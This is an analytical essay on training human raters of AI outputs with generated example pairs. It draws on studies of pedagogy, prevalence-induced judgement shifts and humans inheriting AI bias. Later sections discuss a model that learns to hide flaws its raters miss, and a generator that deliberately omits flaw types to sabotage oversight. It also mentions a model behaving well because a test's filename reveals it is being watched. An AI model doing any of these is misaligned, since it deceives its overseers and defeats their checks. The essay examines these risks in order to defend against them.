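P(teacher shows *d*, if *h* is true) ∝ P(learner believes *h*, after seeing *d*)^α

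P(learner believes *h*, after seeing *d*) ∝ P(teacher shows *d*, if *h* is true) × P(*h*)

In the first equation, a helpful teacher favours examples that lead the learner to the truth. The number α is the strength of that preference, and when it is zero the teacher picks at random from the examples that fit. The second equation is Bayes' theorem. The learner considers how likely a teacher would be to choose these examples if an idea were true, and multiplies that by how plausible the idea seemed beforehand, P(*h*). Each equation depends on the other because the teacher and the learner each anticipate the other. To solve them, one can start with a teacher who picks at random, work out what a learner would infer, then what a teacher would choose for that learner, and repeat until the answers stop changing.

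The researchers tested this model on 73 students with a game about a rectangle hidden on a board. Eighteen first played the teacher, who could see the rectangle and marked points inside or outside it to help someone else find it. Adjusted for area, 87% of the inside points were in the corners, and 97% of the outside points were near the edge. Students then played the learner. Those who believed a teacher had chosen two inside points tended to draw a rectangle with the points in its corners, but those who had picked the points themselves did not.

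The flawed half of a contrasting pair serves the same purpose as a point just outside the edge, so learners may assume that it is only just unacceptable. Suppose every flawed summary in a course at least doubles the size of some effect. A learner who trusts the teacher could conclude that exaggerating by 50% is fine, because a teacher who wanted to rule that out would have included an example. But the generator may have doubled the figures only because doubling is easy.

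The same reasoning applies to whole types of flaw. A learner might have had three lessons, all on invented citations, and be trying to decide whether the model gets only citations wrong or both citations and arithmetic. The two possibilities seemed equally likely to the learner at first.

| What the learner assumes about the lessons | Chance of three citation lessons if only citations fail | Chance if both fail | Belief that only citations fail |
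|---|---|---|---|
| They are random examples, and both types are equally common | 1 | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 | 8/9, or 89% |
| A helpful teacher chose them and would leave out a real type 2% of the time | 1 | 0.02 | 98% |
| They would cover only citations in any case | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The last column is the first chance divided by the sum of the two chances. For random examples, that is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/8), or 8/9. For a helpful teacher, it is 1 ÷ 1.02, or about 98%. With random examples, the learner would need six citation lessons in a row to justify that much confidence.

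The learner's confidence is reasonable only if the 2% figure is right. A generator may leave out arithmetic errors because it can't recognise them or because nobody asked for them. If it leaves out a real type of error 60% of the time, the same three lessons justify only 62.5% confidence (1 ÷ 1.6), and a learner who is 98% sure has trusted the generator's selection too much.

### Children who stopped exploring

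In *The double-edged sword of pedagogy* (2011), Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues tested whether this kind of inference makes people stop looking. They gave 85 preschool children a toy made of coloured pipes that squeaked, lit up, played notes and had a hidden mirror. For one group, an experimenter said she would show how the toy worked, then made it squeak. A second group saw the same demonstration, but she broke off immediately afterwards, saying she had forgotten to write something down. In a third group she seemed to discover the squeak by accident, and a fourth group saw no demonstration. She then left each child to play.

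| What the child saw | Time spent playing | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete lesson | 119 seconds | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| Interrupted lesson | 180 seconds | 5.3 | 1.30 |
| Apparent accident | 133 seconds | 5.9 | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 seconds | 6.2 | 1.15 |

Children who had the complete lesson seemed to see the toy as something that squeaked. They tried fewer actions and found fewer of its three other functions (last column). The statistical tests compared this group with the other three groups combined, so they don't show how much any single change to the lesson helped.

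A second experiment, with 64 children, suggests that a lesson's effect depends on whom it is for. Children the experimenter taught directly found 0.50 other functions on average, and those who overheard her teaching another child found not much more, 0.75. Those who overheard her teaching a parent found 1.31. This last group may have assumed that an adult would need a different lesson, though Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that these children may just have paid less attention to the lesson.

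Raters are adults doing a job, and no known experiment has measured whether teaching them about one kind of flaw makes them search less for others. But the students in the rectangle game also drew conclusions from how someone had chosen the examples, so adults do reason this way.

The interrupted lesson suggests a simple safeguard: tell learners that the set is incomplete. In the third row of the earlier table, a learner who knows that the lessons would cover only citations regardless learns nothing about arithmetic from its absence, so belief stays at 50%. A general disclaimer might not achieve this. Each lesson would probably do better to state which kinds of flaw it covers, which known kinds come later, and that the model may also make errors nobody has catalogued. A course could also include a random sample of natural flaws and tell raters that it is random. Raters could then reasonably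 treat a flaw's absence from that sample as evidence that it is rare.

Bonawitz and colleagues also suggest letting learners investigate before the teaching starts. Raters could use their first hour to look for anything wrong in a batch of outputs, before any lesson narrows their search. This fits the classroom finding that students gained more from an explanation after analysing cases themselves. However, searching for unlisted flaws takes time from the listed ones and may turn up nothing.

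### How the mix of examples moves a rater's standard

Half of the examples in a course of contrasting pairs are flawed, while in a rater's real work only one output in twenty may be. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, found that people approach their next task as if it had the same proportion of flaws as the one they practised on.

In that study, 803 people used a phone app to judge whether pictures of skin lesions showed melanoma or a harmless mole. They worked in blocks of 80 pictures, of which half or a fifth showed melanoma. In some blocks, the app gave the correct answer after each picture. After these blocks, people were more willing to say "melanoma" in the next block if half the pictures had shown it, and less willing if only a fifth had. Blocks without answers had little effect on the next one. Sensitivity (d′) hardly changed, so people had carried over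 a different criterion for saying "melanoma".

The shift was a modest 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations, but it was just as large in the second half of the next block as in the first half. It also didn't appear to fade when more time passed between blocks, though most people did their next block within a day. Participants chose how many blocks to do, hardly any were dermatologists, and the task stayed the same throughout, so the study can't show whether a course would change raters' standards over weeks of real work.

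Even a small shift in c matters when flaws are rare. The more sensitive rater in the earlier example, with a c of zero, caught 40 of the 50 flaws in 1,000 outputs and raised 190 false alarms. If a course in which half the examples were flawed moved c to −0.2, that rater would catch between two and three more flaws and raise about 58 more false alarms. That could be a good trade if a miss would be a disaster, and it could help offset the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss rare targets. But a team should choose it deliberately, not get it as a side effect of the course's format.

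Raters' standards can also drift after the course, when flaws become rare. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* that people may widen a category as its members become rarer. When blue dots became rare, participants started to call purple dots blue. In the study closest to a rater's job, participants played members of an ethics board deciding whether to approve 240 research proposals. Partway through, the researchers made unethical proposals rarer for some participants. Those participants became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, while those who saw a steady mix did not.

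The effect was hard to prevent. In the versions with dots, it persisted when the researchers told people that blue dots would become rarer, when they told people to be consistent, and when they paid people to follow that instruction. A line in a handbook asking raters to keep the same standard would probably not prevent it.

This seems to contradict the low-prevalence effect. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) found that the direction of the effect depends on whether people learn the right answers. In one experiment, 51 people judged coloured dots while the share of blue ones dropped from 50% to 10%. As blue became rare, they called fewer dots blue if they saw the answer after each dot, and more if they saw no answers. The researchers suggest that people without answers notice only how often they say "no" and compensate,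 while people with answers notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious.

Raters typically train on examples with many flaws and are told the answers, then move to a job where flaws are rare and they seldom learn the answers. Wolfe's result and the result with ethics proposals both suggest that this move would make them too suspicious. However, the effect seen with ethics proposals is less dependable. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked novices and medical professionals to spot abnormal white blood cells. They found little or no change in either group when abnormal cells became rare and nobody gave the answers. They note that the widening appears most reliably where there is no clear standard, as with "blue" or "unethical". A rater's standard for whether a conclusion goes too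 far may therefore drift more than the standard for whether a program gives the right average.

One remedy is to end the course with practice on single outputs, where flaws are as rare as they are in the raters' real work and raters are told the correct answers. In a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, which used rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had just practised with rare targets and been told the answers did not widen their idea of what counted as a target once the answers stopped.

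Practice with too few errors can instead make raters too reluctant to report them. In the blood-cell study, 12 novices finished their practice on a set with answers, in which a fifth of the cells were targets. They then judged a set without answers, in which half were targets. Their c was about 0.9, a strong reluctance to say "abnormal", and it was no lower by the end of that set. Feedback may not fix this. *When experience does not promote expertise*, which concerns security staff who check identity cards, reports that feedback shifted people's criterion when fakes were rare, and its data did not support using feedback to reduce missed fakes. A team would therefore have to measure c after the last lesson and again some weeks into the job, and adjust the mix if raters had become too suspicious or too lenient.

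### Mistakes that outlast the AI that made them

A generator will sometimes mislabel a pair. Its errors tend to follow a pattern, and learners can learn that pattern, whereas they might treat scattered errors as noise.

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) showed this with an invented disease. Participants looked at pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells and decided whether each patient was ill. They knew the rule (for half of them, more dark cells than light meant the patient was ill) and had to pass a practice test before they started. Some then received recommendations from what they believed was an AI. The advice was right for every mix of cells except 40% dark and 60% light, for which it was always wrong. The table shows how often people misjudged those samples in two of the experiments, each with nearly 200 participants.

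| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: AI advice, then none | 35% | 18% |
| Second experiment: no advice in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Third experiment: AI advice, then none | 37% | 33% |
| Third experiment: no advice, then AI advice | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its mistake after the advice stopped. In the third experiment, their error rate hardly fell. The people in the last row had just done 40 samples on their own with few errors, but this did not protect them once the advice began.

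The mistake spread to new cases too. The second phase of the second experiment included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. People who had worked with the AI classified an average of 2.9 of these in the direction of its error, compared with 2.2 for the others. Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have learned the AI's pattern, or may have lost the habit of looking closely and needed time to recover it. The results on the evenly mixed samples favour learning, since careless looking alone would not push people's answers in one direction.

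The AI in these experiments gave advice during the task, whereas a generator would supply the answer key for a course, which could have a stronger effect. The participants already knew the correct rule and could see that the advice broke it, and 81% of those in the third experiment noticed that the AI made mistakes. Raters often won't know the rule until the lessons teach it, so they will have less reason to question a wrong answer.

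The problem extends beyond pictures of cells. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2025) ran experiments with 1,401 participants and found that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves. The effect was larger than when people interacted with other people, and participants often didn't realise how much the AI had influenced them.

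A warning about AI errors helps a little. In later experiments with the same tissue task, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* compared three groups of students, 175 in total. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and the third read nothing about its accuracy.

| What students read about the AI | Errors on the biased samples with advice | Errors after the advice stopped |
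|---|---|---|
| 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing | 29% | 19% |

The two statements mean the same thing, but the one about errors seems to have protected people more. However, the only clear difference was between the first and third groups, in the later part of the phase with advice. After the advice stopped, the differences between groups could have been due to chance, and the warning did not stop the bias from spreading to evenly mixed samples. Students who had read nothing estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, fairly close to the true rate of 17%, but still followed its bad advice. In a third experiment, a general warning gave some protection, but people with AI advice still made more errors than people without it.

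Removing wrong labels is therefore safer than warning raters about them, and checking each type of error separately is safer than sampling pairs at random. Suppose 10 of a course's 300 pairs have the wrong label. Only 3% of the labels are wrong, but if those 10 pairs are the only lessons on averaging, the course teaches raters the error. An inspector who sampled 30 pairs at random would expect to find just one of them. Where possible, raters should also be able to check an answer for themselves, for example by running both programs on a few rows of data.

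### When the overseen model adapts to its raters

A course might avoid all these problems and make its raters much better at catching invented citations. If their verdicts are used to train the model that writes the summaries, the model will invent fewer citations, and its remaining flaws will be mostly the kinds the raters miss.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that human approval, when used to train AI agents that do safety research, rewards work that looks right to the people judging it. The errors that survive will tend to be ones those people don't notice, and further training may make the errors harder to see. The paper does not test this.

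Suppose the model's summaries contain 100 flaws, half of them invented citations and half arithmetic errors. Trained raters catch 90% of the invented citations and 20% of the arithmetic errors. Assume that each round of training the model removes the flaws raters catch and leaves the rest unchanged.

| | Citation flaws | Arithmetic flaws | All flaws | Caught by raters | Missed by raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
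| Before training | 50 | 50 | 100 | 55 (55%) | 45 |
| After one round | 5 | 40 | 45 | 12.5 (28%) | 32.5 |
| After two rounds | 0.5 | 32 | 32.5 | 6.9 (21%) | 25.6 |

The raters' skills never change, but the share of flaws they catch falls from 55% to 21%. The training still does some good, because the summaries have fewer flaws of both kinds. However, the improvement looks larger than it is. The number of flaws that raters catch falls by 88%, while the number they miss falls by only 43%, so a manager who judged the model only by the flaws raters caught would think it was nearly fixed.

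It may also be too optimistic to assume that everything else stays the same. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on approval, it produced about as many incorrect programs as before, but people found them harder to recognise. If a model replaces flaws that raters catch with ones they miss, the number of missed flaws could rise.

Updating the curriculum helps only for a while, since each new lesson leads the model's training to remove one more kind of flaw and leave the ones raters still miss. A developer could slow this down by keeping some trained raters' verdicts out of the model's training and using them only to evaluate it. The separation would have to be strict, because if the developer made ten versions of the model and released the one those raters liked best, their blind spots would still affect the result, though probably less than if the model had trained on thousands of their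 verdicts. Where outputs can be checked with tests, the developer could reward the model for passing them instead, but models can also learn to pass weak tests with wrong outputs.

The paper lists selecting and training judges among the ways to improve human judgement, along with clearer interfaces and structured discussion, but says these are probably insufficient because human judgement is itself limited. It considers it more promising to break hard judgements into easier ones, or to train models on tasks that people can check in the hope that the skill carries over, but says neither approach yet works for the hardest research judgements. The paper is about safety research whose errors might not be discovered until after a dangerous system was in use. When errors are discovered soon, as when a client recalculates a report, a company can find out what its raters are missing and respond.

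### A generator with aims of its own

So far the generator has left things out by accident. A generator with aims of its own could leave out certain flaws on purpose, so that raters never learned to look for them and would miss them later. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* distinguishes deliberate sabotage of safety research from honest error and sets sabotage aside. In rater training, this danger has been argued for but not demonstrated.

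Omissions are arguably difficult to detect. An expert or a test can catch a false label, but every pair in a course that leaves out some kinds of error could still be valid, realistic and useful. Learners would also be likely to take the missing errors as a sign that the model doesn't make them, like the trusting learner who became 98% sure that the model's arithmetic was sound.

There are reasons not to exaggerate the risk that a generator will deliberately leave certain flaws out of its lessons. It would need to know which flaws would matter later and keep them out of every lesson, even when someone asked for them by name. People who already knew about a kind of flaw could notice that it was missing. The concern is strongest for flaws that few people know about, which an honest generator is also most likely to miss.

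Someone looking at the finished course might not be able to tell the two cases apart, but they can add a missing kind of flaw without knowing why it is missing. The generator should not decide alone what the course covers, and it should not mark the final test.

### Checking the curriculum

A coverage audit compares the course with the flaws that occur naturally in the model's work. For example, a company could sort the flaws that reviewers found over three months and compare them with the generator's lessons.

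| Kind of flaw | Share of natural flaws | Share of lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 40% | 80% |
| Wrong arithmetic | 35% | 18% |
| Conclusion too strong for the evidence | 20% | 2% |
| Contrary evidence left out | 5% | none |

The two columns don't have to match, because a rare flaw may be dangerous and a common one may be easy to learn. But the company should be able to explain each large gap, and in this example it would struggle to justify the gaps in the last two rows.

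The audit also needs enough natural flaws. If one flaw in 50 is of a particular kind, a random sample of 50 flaws has a 64% chance of including that kind, and a sample of 200 has a 98% chance. These figures assume that reviewers recognise the flaw when they see it. If every reviewer misses a kind of flaw, it won't appear in either column, however many outputs they read.

The paper on automated research suggests an exercise that could find some of these. One team prompts an AI agent to hide errors in a body of research, and another team tries to find them with an agent's help. The exercise would produce a list of errors that get past reviewers, and the first team would know where the errors are. But the errors would still be planted, and an agent told to hide errors might choose different ones from those a model makes unprompted.

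A team could use a generator that is independent of the overseen model, but independence is hard to verify because even models from different companies can share many blind spots. In theory, independence may be more useful against deliberate omission, since a separately built model would have less incentive to hide the overseen model's flaws. A team could check for independence by giving a candidate generator some of the overseen model's outputs with known, naturally occurring flaws, mixed with sound ones, and counting how many of the flaws it recognises.

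Hidden tests with natural flaws offer broader protection because they measure raters' skill rather than the course's content. Experts would collect and label the outputs, and neither the generator nor the overseen model would have access to them. A low score on arithmetic errors would alert the team, whether the cause was a blind spot, a wrong label or a deliberate choice by the generator. Including sound outputs at their usual rate would also show whether the course had made raters too suspicious. The team would have to keep adding recent outputs and should report scores on old and new flaws separately, because raters might still catch 80% of last year's flaws after the model had started making different ones.

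Human-written lessons don't depend on a generator, but they take more time and money to produce. In a mixed course, people could write the first lesson on each kind of flaw, and the generator could then produce variations for practice. People would still choose the topics and write the explanations that learners rely on to judge whether a label is right. No known experiment has compared a mixed course with one written entirely by AI.

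People have blind spots too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that AI agents may make mistakes that no human colleague would. In its example, an agent writes a test for whether another model is scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py". The model being tested could read the filename and behave well because of it. This mistake is easy to fix, but a person listing the ways an experiment can go wrong might never think of it.
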